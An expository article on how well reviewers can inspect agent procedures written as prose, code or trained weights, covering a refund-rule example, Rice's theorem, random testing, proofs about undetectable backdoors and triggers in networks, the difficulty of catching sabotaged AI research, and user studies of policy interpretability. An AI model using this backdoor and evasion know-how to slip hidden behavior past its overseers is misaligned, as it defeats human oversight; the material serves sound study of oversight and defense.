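# How well human overseers can inspect prose instructions, executable code and learned policies

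## The three forms of a procedure and what inspection means

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps. It reads a request, calls a tool, looks at the result and picks the next step. For recurring jobs, the agent needs procedural knowledge (knowledge of how to do something) stored for reuse. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) distinguishes this from semantic memory, which holds facts, and episodic memory, which holds records of past events. An agent can have a correct definition of a refund and a log of a hundred refunds it has paid, but still have no procedure for deciding the next one.

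Developers can write that procedure in ordinary language, write it as a program, or train it into the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine the network's output. The choice affects oversight because it determines what a person has to inspect. Before a company lets an agent pay out money, someone ought to check the procedure for things nobody wanted in it, and they could be checking a page of text, a script or a file of several billion numbers.

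### The parts of a skill

A skill is a reusable package of procedural knowledge that an agent loads or calls when a task fits it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 65 papers on agent skills, write the definition as S = (C, π, T, R):

- C, the applicability condition, takes what the agent observes and its current goal, and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if not.
- π, the policy, takes the observation and the history so far, and returns the next action or a call to another skill.
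- T, the termination condition, returns 1 once the skill has finished, successfully or not.
- R, the interface, holds the skill's name, the parameters it accepts and what it returns, so that other software can call it.

Jiang and colleagues defend the four parts by taking each away. Without C the skill cannot select itself. Without T a caller does not know when to resume, without R no program can invoke the skill, and without π only a label remains. The definition also keeps skills apart from tools, which are single calls with no decisions inside, and from plans, which an agent makes for one session and throws away. (The word "policy" in this definition covers any form of π. A *learned* policy is the trained kind only.)

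A reviewer (a person who checks a procedure before or during its use) can find a fault in any of the four parts. The steps may be flawless while C is too broad, so that the skill runs in cases its author never considered. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival definition with six parts: activation condition, instructions, constraints, tools, policy and intended effects. Having the intended effects in writing helps a reviewer, who can compare them with what the skill does.

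### Prose, code and trained weights

Prose instructions are a procedure written in ordinary language. A language model, called the interpreting model, reads them and carries them out, so the behavior depends on both the text and the model.

Executable code is a procedure written in a programming language, which a computer runs by fixed rules. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps its skills as JavaScript functions. Jiang and colleagues see determinism as the main advantage of code, because ordinary software testing works when the same inputs give the same outputs. But the inputs include anything the program reads from a clock, disk or network, and code skills break easily when an outside service changes.

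A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions, stored in the trained weights of a neural network. AgentTuning, for example, put know-how into the weights of Llama models by training them on records of GPT-4, a larger model, doing agent tasks. *TalentRL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the main distinction between prose and programs, which stay outside the model where people can inspect them, and procedures stored in the model's parameters or, in the case of latent skills, in trained vectors.

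In practice the forms mix. Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic developed and released as an open standard, defines a skill as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and prose instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Microsoft's documentation page *Agent Skills* gives the example of an expense-report skill that contains instructions in SKILL.md, a Python script named validate.py, a policy FAQ and a blank report. The agent starts each run with only the names and descriptions of its skills, at about 100 tokens (word fragments) each. It loads the full instructions when a task matches a description, opens the other files as it needs them, and runs a script only if it decides to call one. The description therefore serves as C. The format has no field for T, so an author who wants to specify when the skill stops has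 to do so in the prose instructions.

A hybrid package is harder to review than its files would be separately. Jiang and colleagues describe a "boundary ambiguity" in which the agent has to choose between instructions and code that conflict. A reviewer who reads validate.py carefully can tell what the script does when it runs, but not whether the agent will run it or respect its output. Reviewers also need to read the metadata. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a fragment of text in a metadata file can override an agent's decisions as effectively as code can.

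### One refund rule in three forms

Suppose a shop's rule is "approve refunds under $100" and a customer asks for a refund of 90 Kuwaiti dinars. One dinar bought 3.2083 dollars at the rate for 25 November 2026 in FXFeed's *USD to KWD exchange rate API* (2026), so the request is worth about $289. The shop does not want its agent to approve it.

In prose, the rule is a single sentence. Most people would read the dollar sign and conclude that 90 dinars is not under $100. But the sentence doesn't say to check the currency, give an exchange rate, or specify whether to convert the amount, refuse it or pass it to a member of staff, so the outcome depends on how the model interprets it. One model may convert and refuse, another may compare 90 with 100 and approve, and the same model may do different things on different days. A reviewer can therefore read the entire procedure and still be unable to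 predict what will happen.

As code, the rule might look like this:

```python
def approve(request):
    return request.amount < 100
```

Now the outcome is certain. The program compares two numbers without their currencies, so it approves 90 every time because 90 is less than 100. It would also refuse 9,000 Japanese yen, which is worth well under $100. A reviewer who asks how the program handles currency can easily see the flaw. But reviewers may not ask, because the code doesn't mention currency and the line that is there looks exactly like the rule.

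For the learned policy, suppose the shop trains a network on two years of staff decisions, all about refunds in dollars. A reviewer who inspects the weights can't find a rule about currency or see that one is missing. If the shop holds back some of its records as a test, those records are also in dollars, and the network passes. The reviewer sees how the network handles dinars only when somebody submits a request in dinars, and the result covers only that request. Another request, in yen or for 95 dinars, needs its own test.

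The fault is arguably in C in all three versions, because a skill that applied only to "refund requests in US dollars" would never have been used on a request in dinars.

### What a reviewer can do

Reading is the check that takes the least effort, and it works on prose and code but not on raw weights. Even with code, it has limits. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) points out that every line of a program can be visible while nobody can follow its execution, as with a climate model that runs through billions of steps. Comments can also mislead a reviewer. If the programmer had written "amount is in US dollars" above the refund function, running the code would never have checked whether that was true.

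A reviewer can also run a procedure in any of the three forms and watch what happens. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) does this for prose skills by giving one model the same task twice, with and without the skill, and comparing what the agent read, wrote, searched for and executed. The reviewer can then look more closely at actions that occur only in the run with the skill, such as a write to a file that the other run never touched. Most of the effects this method found were in tasks that the agent usually passed anyway, where a comparison of pass rates could show little change.

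Testing means running the procedure and comparing the result with an expected answer. Code that passes a test today will pass it tomorrow on the same inputs, but a pass for prose is one draw from the interpreting model's possible responses, so a tester has to repeat the test and report a rate. A rate is weaker evidence, but people do collect it. SkillsBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues rely on, automatically checks the outcomes of 86 tasks over 7,308 agent runs, with and without skills.

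A proof covers every input. Badhe and colleagues describe SemiA, a system that translates a skill into logical rules and checks whether certain safety conditions always hold. The guarantee covers only what the translation captures. It also depends on someone stating the right condition. A proof that the refund function approves exactly the amounts below 100 would succeed even if that were the wrong condition.

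The remaining option is to probe the internals by examining a network's weights and the values it computes as it runs. People usually associate this with learned policies, but it is also relevant to prose instructions because the model that interprets them is itself a trained network.

### Hidden and unintended behavior

The missing currency check was a mistake, but someone who stood to profit could have left it out on purpose, and the code would be identical. The cases differ in how the fault came about. Behavior is unintended if nobody meant to put it in, and hidden if a person or model put it in and concealed it. Public registries already carry malicious skills with hidden behavior.

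A clean inspection is weaker evidence against sabotage than against honest mistakes. Ordinary tests have a fair chance of hitting a mistake because nobody placed it to avoid them, whereas a person who conceals something can plan around the expected checks. The extreme case is a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular input, called its trigger. Any test that doesn't include the trigger will miss it. An experiment on detecting honest mistakes is therefore poor evidence about detecting sabotage, and vice versa.

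Unintended behavior can also appear after the review. Jiang and colleagues point out that changes in tools, data formats or surrounding workflows can make a skill misbehave even if nobody has edited it. For example, the refund rule was sound while every customer paid in dollars, but it went wrong when the shop opened in Kuwait.

### Measuring inspection

Two rates measure how well reviewers find faults. The detection rate is the share of planted or real faults that they find. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that they wrongly flag. Both are needed, because a reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

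Simulatability is a different kind of measure. It is how accurately a person who has seen a procedure can predict what it will do. The term comes from research on explaining models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it for how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input, such as what the agent will do with a request for $90. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input with its output and predicts what happens after a change to the input. For example, the person might see that the agent approved $90 and predict what it would have done if the 90 had been dinars. This is much closer to what a reviewer needs. Some studies put these questions to language models in place of people, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses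 both people and models. A language model's score does not measure human oversight. A person can also have a high average score on everyday inputs and still get the dinar case wrong.

Rare faults make all of this harder. Suppose a registry holds 1,000 skills, of which 10 are bad, and that reviewers have a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. They flag 6 of the 10 bad skills. They also flag 5% of the 990 sound ones, which is about 50. Of some 56 flagged skills, then, 6 are bad, or about 11%. In general, with a share p of bad items, a detection rate t and a false alarm rate f:

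share of flagged items that are bad = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

Catching more faults does little to raise the share of flags that are correct. Reviewers who found all 10 bad skills at the same false alarm rate would be right about 17% of their flags. For half their flags to be right with 60% detection, they would need a false alarm rate near 0.6%, which is 6 wrong flags among 990 sound skills. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces the argument to Stefan Axelsson, who made it in 2000 about network intrusion detection software, and finds that the field still underestimates how low the false alarm rate has to be.

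Real reviewers can do much worse than these invented ones. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors rated 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones as at least 50% likely to be sabotaged. At the same rates, if 1% of 10,000 assignments were sabotaged, auditors would correctly flag about 55 and wrongly flag about 3,435, so about 1.6% of flags would be correct. This assumes that auditors would behave the same way if they knew sabotage was rare, and they might well not.

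Experiments tend to contain a far higher proportion of bad items than the world does, which makes reviewers' flags look more reliable. If half the skills in a test set were bad, 92% of the flags from the imaginary reviewers above would be correct, even though the reviewers had not changed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) cautions that precision, the usual name for the share of flags that are correct, misleads when the test set has too many of the rare items. Detection and false alarm rates do not depend on the proportion of bad items, so long as reviewers keep the same habits in both settings.

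### The usual ranking of the forms

Jiang and colleagues also rank the forms. They call prose skills "easy to author and audit", but open to several interpretations and impossible to test with traditional methods. They describe code as deterministic and testable, and learned policies as opaque. Many in the field would accept some version of this ranking, and few dispute the point about learned policies. Leung and colleagues, for example, also describe knowledge in a model's parameters as flexible but opaque.

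The ranking of prose is not consistent. Badhe and colleagues order the formats by how much a machine can verify before anything runs, and they put prose last, with nothing verifiable. They also say that no current format, however formal its code, verifies the prose instructions or the activation condition in advance. *SoK* is inconsistent about prose too. A later passage calls natural-language skills the hardest to govern, because they resist static analysis (automatic examination of a program's text), unit tests and sandboxing (running a program in a sealed-off environment). The ranking of learned policies also varies. One passage lists them with code among the forms open to formal verification, and another puts them with prose among those that are much harder to audit rigorously.

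Much of the conflict comes from the word "audit", which covers both a person reading a procedure and a machine checking it. Monperrus keeps these apart, with a separate question for each property and a verdict for each medium:

| Question | Written language | Model weights | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader locate a piece of knowledge and read it? | yes | no | yes |
| Do two competent readers recover the same content? | partly | no | yes |
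| Can a machine check whether it is valid? | no | partly | yes |

Weights are marked "partly" because a machine can query a model automatically, but this checks only what the model has encoded, not whether it is true of the world.

By these verdicts, code matches or beats prose on every row, and the claim that prose is "easy to audit" weakens to "easy to read". Neither the table nor the ranking is based on counts of the faults reviewers caught. Jiang and colleagues built their categories by sorting existing systems, and Monperrus argues from citations and from the nature of each medium. An experiment could still contradict the ranking. If prose is easy to audit, reviewers who can only read should find a fault in prose at least as often as the same fault in code. Once they can run tests, they should find it more often in code. They should do badly with learned policies until they have a way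 to see inside them.

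## What theory says can be known from a procedure's text or weights

Some limits on inspection follow from mathematics alone. The oldest concerns code, which people usually consider the easiest form to check.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what an arbitrary program does. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem applies to "Does this program ever approve a refund of $500?" because the question is about behavior, but not to "Does this program contain the number 100?", which a computer can answer by searching the text.

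The proof supposes that somebody has a checker that answers the refund question correctly for every program. Take any program, call it q, and write this:

```python
def approve(request):
    q()
    return True
```

The function runs q and then, in its last line, approves whatever it was given. It therefore approves a $500 refund if q finishes and nothing if q runs forever, so the checker's answer would reveal whether q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every q. (If one could, it could be used to write another that reads the text of any program, works out whether that program would finish when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would finish if and only if it didn't finish, which is a contradiction.) So the checker can't exist. The same argument works for other questions about behavior if the last line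 is changed to the behavior being asked about. If a program that runs forever already counts as a yes, the argument uses the opposite question.

If a refund program can make a bad approval, someone who runs it on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually find one. If it can't, the search never ends, and the tester can never declare the program sound. A tool that always gives an answer must therefore miss some bad programs, flag some sound ones, or both.

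### Restricted languages and attached proofs

Rice's theorem limits methods that must work on all programs. A person can still know everything about a particular program, such as the one-line refund function, and a checker can be perfect on a limited class of programs if it rejects everything outside that class.

One way to limit the class is to bound loops and inputs. Suppose every loop must end after a fixed number of steps, and refund amounts are whole cents up to $10,000. A computer can try all million possible amounts within seconds. A choice of 150 currencies raises the total to 150 million cases, which is still manageable. A free-text field of 100 characters, each a letter or a space, multiplies the total by about 10^143, giving more cases than any computer could ever try. If the loops were bounded but the inputs were not, every run would end, but there would still be no general method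 for deciding whether some input leads to a bad approval.

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) restricted the programming language used to write policies for driving a simulated racing car. Programs could use arithmetic, conditions and a few operations on past sensor readings, and the operation that combines many readings could look back only a fixed number of steps, five in the racing experiments. The programs had access to 29 sensors, but the example for acceleration uses only two, the car's position on the track and its engine speed. With these restrictions, existing verification software could check several properties of the programs. The programs drove more smoothly than the neural networks they were built to imitate, but performed less well overall. A car's controls fit into a small language fairly naturally, but it is less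 clear that a policy for handling customer complaints would.

Reviewers can also require a proof with the program, an approach computer scientists call proof-carrying code. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, because the reviewer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this checking. The approach shifts work from the reviewer to the author, but it means rejecting a sound program if its author can't find a proof.

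The shop might require a proof that the refund rule approves only requests worth less than 100 US dollars. No valid proof exists for the one-line function because the statement is false, and an author who tried to write one would soon notice that the currency is missing. The shop still relies on people to read the condition correctly, and people can misread formal specifications too.

### Why prose is a different case

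Besides the text and the interpreting model, the behavior of prose instructions depends on the context:

behavior = f(text, interpreting model, context)

The context is everything else the model receives, such as the customer's message, the results of tool calls, other skills and the operator's standing instructions. A reviewer who reads only the SKILL.md file knows one of the three inputs.

Code also needs an interpreter and inputs, so the formula could describe it too, but a programming language has a specification. If a Python interpreter evaluated `90 < 100` as false, everyone would call it a bug. No specification settles what a language model must do when it reads "approve refunds under $100". One model might approve a refund of 90 dinars and another might refuse it, and both can be defended as following the instruction. A person who reads the instruction and predicts a refusal is relying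 on their own interpretation, which may differ from the model's.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) uses a similar formula in a proof about language models. The output depends on the weights and the input, which includes the system prompt and instruction template. If the model picks its words at random, the output also depends on the random numbers used. Someone with all of this could reproduce any run exactly. Reviewers seldom have it all, since many companies rent their models and never see the weights.

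Rice's theorem is not what makes prose hard to check. A model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output always finishes, and it has only finitely many possible inputs. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of just 1,000 tokens. (The theorem does return if the agent can write programs and run them without limit.)

A company can reduce the uncertainty by using one version of a model and controlling what else enters the context. The reviewer then approves the text and model together, and needs to review them again when the model changes. Even then, a backdoor in the model's weights could affect a skill whose text is harmless.

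### What random testing can do

Anyone can test prose, code or a learned policy by running it on random inputs. If a trigger occurs in a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a trigger appears on average once in a million inputs, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. A 50% chance requires about 693,000 tests, and a 95% chance requires about 3 million. An agent that handles a million requests a month has a 63% chance of encountering the trigger in its first month.

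After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the procedure fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs. That still allows about 300 failures a month for the agent with a million monthly requests. Prose instructions need more tests, because the model may misbehave on only some of the runs that contain the trigger. If it misbehaves on one in five of those runs, the 1% chance of catching the problem falls to 0.2%.

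All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. The shop's records do not, because they are all in dollars. A saboteur can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally, such as a particular string of 12 letters and digits. There are about 4.7 × 10^18 such strings, so random guessing has almost no chance of finding the right one.

Code is somewhat easier to test because software can record which lines the tests ran. If 10,000 tests never entered a branch, the record shows this, and a person can read that branch. Prose has no equally dependable record of which sentences influenced the model, though a reader may still notice an odd exception. A network's weights contain no lines to read. Even for code, the record helps only when the fault has its own branch. A single test runs every line of the refund function, so the record doesn't reveal that the currency check is missing.

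### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who has a network's weights can inspect them as well as test the network on inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases inspecting the weights doesn't help to detect a backdoor.

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure accuracy on applications it held back, but this check misses behavior on rare inputs. A dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power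 of the problem's size.

In the black-box version, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help an outsider produce new ones. The backdoor can also survive further training by the usual method. The theorem's main limit is that it doesn't guarantee the backdoor stays hidden from someone who examines the network's internals.

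In the white-box version, the bank has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The guarantee is much stronger, but the proofs cover only particular networks with a single hidden layer, not large language models. One proof concerns random Fourier features, which draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. The other concerns a simple network with a different activation function and assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training. In the lattice version, anyone who sees one altered input can make more.

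In the white-box cases, a proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data would not be enough for the bank, which would also have to certify the random numbers used in training.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that the lattice-based result has a serious weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the backdoor's own, so the key gives its owner no special power, although the tampering remains undetectable.

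Their own theorem covers deep networks and a different kind of backdoor, which lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Under a lattice assumption, outsiders can't find such pairs efficiently. No test can reliably detect whether somebody planted the backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. An exhaustive search could find such a pair, but honest networks of this type contain them too.

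The guarantee holds only under fairly strict conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The guarantee also weakens as the first layer compresses less. If that layer turns n numbers into m, any test's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an image network with n = 784 and m = 256, which gives a bound of about 0.57. A test with that advantage would be right about 79% of the time on an even mix of honest and tampered networks, so the theorem guarantees rather little at this size.

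These results depend on cryptographic assumptions, and new attacks on cryptography were reported in autumn 2026. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, a new quantum attack applies to lattices with special algebraic structure. The 2022 proof relies on the hardness of problems about lattices in general, and Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices. Days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, but not in the US post-quantum standards. The black-box theorem needs only some one-way function to exist, so the failure of particular systems doesn't overturn it. If one of the assumptions did fail, the corresponding guarantee of undetectability would fail too, which would help reviewers.

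Who trained the network also matters. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a dishonest trainer, whereas an outsider may only be able to slip bad examples into the training data. Kaneko proves that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if the rule for its trigger enters training only through the labels of such examples. To install the backdoor, training must produce a model that tells triggers from other inputs, so the training procedure must be able to learn the rule. A defender with as many labeled examples could learn it by running the same procedure.

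Kaneko also tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn. This is somewhat reassuring, but the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger, which a reviewer who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor won't have. The proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

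### Catching the trigger or removing the backdoor

A defender may only need to recognize a backdoor's trigger when it arrives, rather than decide whether the whole model is sound. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the function's answer on that trigger and on at most a small share ε of other inputs. The defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

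With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of that type can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rarity makes a trigger harder to find by random testing, but it can also expose the trigger, because a function that makes an exception for very few inputs looks unusual for its type.

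When computing power is limited, the possibility of a defense depends heavily on the form of the function. Christiano and colleagues give a defense for small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender counts the questions and rejects any input that needed too many, which takes very little computation. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any particular answer 20 questions deep, so an exception that affects very few inputs has to sit far down the tree. For general circuits, no efficient defense exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs, are possible.

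General circuits can be written as ordinary code, so the negative result applies to unrestricted code as well as to large networks. A small decision tree is easy to defend even if a computer learned it from data. On this evidence, limits on what a procedure can express matter more than whether a person wrote it or a machine trained it. However, the trigger in the game is random. If the attacker could choose it, as real saboteurs usually can, defense would be impossible in this model.

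It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging a classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input, so that a small change can't flip the decision. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's change can be. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) goes further and compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

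Their simplest example is a program that adds whole numbers on a clock face with n positions but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the final result is x + y if all three answers are right, which happens about 61% of the time. After many repetitions with fresh values of u, the most common result is almost certainly correct, though the user never learns which sums were wrong.

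The trick depends on a property of addition that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simpler rules, including shallow decision trees. These assumptions concern the task and the data, so a dishonest trainer can't break them by tampering with the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no such method works for every distribution of data. No similar property is obvious for an agent that answers complaints.

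### Ordinary procedures and ordinary reviewers

The impossibility results above show that some program or network defeats every method of a given kind. They don't show how many skills in a public registry do so. Someone can get a bad refund rule past a shop without lattice cryptography if the reviewers overlook a plainly wrong line.

The positive results also concern checks run by computers. A test can count as efficient and still take years, and a check that a computer finishes in a fraction of a second may be useless to a person reading a printout of a tree with 10,000 branches. None of the theorems accounts for a reviewer's time, attention or knowledge of the business.

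## Experiments that show people the same procedure in different forms

The most direct way to measure how well people read a procedure is to give them the procedure in several forms and ask the same questions about each. The content stays the same, so a difference in the answers should come from the form.

The experiments below presented small policies for cars, robots and games in different forms, but never as raw weights. Besides text and code, they mostly used decision trees, which are close to code because each branch is an if-else statement drawn as a diagram. Researchers can also extract such trees from trained networks.

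### Predicting a car's next move

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, recruited 231 people online to predict what a simulated car would do on a highway. Each person watched a one-minute video of the car, then four clips of eight seconds. After each clip they picked the car's next actions from five options, one of which was "none of the above", and rated their confidence. Then they answered the same four questions again, this time with the car's policy in front of them. The researchers assigned each person one of four forms at random:

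- a decision tree
- text, in which someone had described the tree in ordinary English
- simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

Everyone answered with and without the policy, so the researchers could score the improvement:

score = Σ c₂δ₂ − Σ c₁δ₁

Here δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and the subscripts mark the round. Someone who was wrong four times and then right four times, always with full confidence, would score 8, and someone who repeated their answers with the same confidence would score 0.

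People got 1.26 more of the four questions right with the tree than with simplified text, and 1.14 more than with ordinary text. On the improvement score, the tree scored 2.5 points higher than simplified text and the program scored 1.4 points higher. Tambwekar and colleagues report a lead for the program only on this score. They give the gaps between groups but not the share of questions each group got right, so it isn't clear whether people with the tree predicted the car well or only better than the other groups did.

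Programming experience changed the ranking. Tambwekar and colleagues found that participants who reported little computer science experience had better prediction scores with simplified text than with the tree or the program. Some of these participants found the program discouraging, and one called it "functionally useless" for the task.

The size of this reversal is a little uncertain. The effect of low experience was 2.16 points for the tree and 1.44 for the program. If these figures are adjustments to the overall gaps of 2.5 and 1.4, as they often are in a regression of this kind, then among inexperienced people the tree would still lead simplified text by about 0.4 points and the program would tie with it, so there would be no reversal. Either way, the tree and the program helped mainly people who were used to such formats.

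This matters when a company chooses its reviewers. In the refund example, the person most likely to think of customers in Kuwait may be a sales manager who can't read Python.

### Checking everything that a specification allows

Each highway clip covered one situation, but a reviewer usually has to know whether a procedure is safe in every situation that might arise. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this broader judgment with formal specifications, which are exact statements of how a system may behave. They used signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. G means that a condition holds at every moment in an interval, and F means that it holds at some moment in the interval.

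Suppose a robot has 30 steps to reach a goal and loses if it comes within one square of an opponent. Someone might write:

G[0,20] (distance to opponent > 1) and F[0,30] (at the goal)

The robot's planner can choose any path that fits the specification. Most of the paths a reader thinks of will win, but the distance rule ends at step 20, so the robot could walk into an opponent at step 25 and still obey the specification. To notice this, the reader has to look for a path that loses.

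The 62 participants judged specifications for a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. After some practice, each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification written as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants chose one of three answers: every permitted plan wins, no plan can satisfy the specification, or some permitted plan loses.

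People were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

The form made no significant difference. The 62 people made 1,860 judgments, which is enough to reveal a large gap between forms but not one of a few percentage points. The result still counts against the idea that plain English makes a procedure easy to check, because the English version should have helped if the symbols had been the main obstacle. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

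Participants were mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For oversight, accepting a faulty specification is a worse error than rejecting a valid one, because the fault goes unnoticed. The scores don't give an exact detection rate, though. The researchers marked participants wrong if they rejected a losing specification because they thought no plan could satisfy it, even though that rejection would have kept the robot from running.

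Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which students and specialists who knew a related logic judged whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better overall. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every set of cases except one, in which the sequence broke the formula.

Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable and found 25 that claimed it was interpretable to people. None of the 25 had tested that claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

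### Does more work help?

People may have scored low because they didn't think hard enough. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) at the same laboratory tried to fix this with active learning, in which students work through examples themselves. Each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game as valid or invalid.

A control group judged whether a specification was valid without drawing anything. Two other groups first had to draw paths for the robot that obeyed the specification. They drew three winning paths before calling it valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked every path against the specification and rejected those that broke it.

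| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing paths nearly doubled the time people spent, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Each group had only about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 10 points. The results do show that requiring a little extra effort does not make people reliable.

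Hurley and colleagues offered two answers instead of three, so guessing alone would give 50%, and participants no longer had to know why a specification was invalid. The rise from 45% to 65% therefore should not be read as progress between the experiments.

The paths people drew may explain why the extra work helped so little. When a specification was invalid, the people who got it wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had understood the rules well enough to find real winning paths, and apparently took these as proof that the specification was valid. But three winning paths can't show that failure is impossible. Asking for them may have kept people from looking for a losing path, which would have shown that the specification was invalid. Without feedback, people also made more basic mistakes, and 34% of the paths they drew broke the specification.

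One participant took the opposite approach and imagined a robot that wanted to get caught. If the robot couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to look for cases like this, or having software generate them. They also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes in their work, would do better than experts in logic, a question these two experiments don't answer.

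The second experiment makes the tendency to accept invalid specifications less certain, because the validity of a specification had no significant effect on whether people judged it correctly. People may accept specifications too readily only in some settings. The drawing requirement, the simpler answers and the smaller sample are all possible reasons why the two experiments differed.

### Someone else picks the case

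People do far better when they only have to apply a rule to a given case. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) asked 25 people 60 questions each about agents that drove on a highway, sorted patients in an emergency or played a hand game called chopsticks. Each question showed a situation and a rule, and the participant said whether the agent would take a certain action, such as speeding up. Participants were right 92.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and took 32.5 seconds per question on average.

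The rules came in several logically equivalent forms, all written as bulleted English. One was disjunctive normal form, which lists alternatives, each with its own set of conditions, such as "A and B, or C and D". This form had no significant effect on accuracy, speed or confidence, although many researchers assume it is the easiest for people.

Wording had more effect. Accuracy fell somewhat when a rule applied "not" to a whole group of conditions, and 23 of the 25 participants said "none of" was particularly difficult. Longer rules took more time but did not significantly lower accuracy. This finding is limited because Booth and colleagues dropped two of the forms after people in pilot studies refused to work through the very long rules in those forms.

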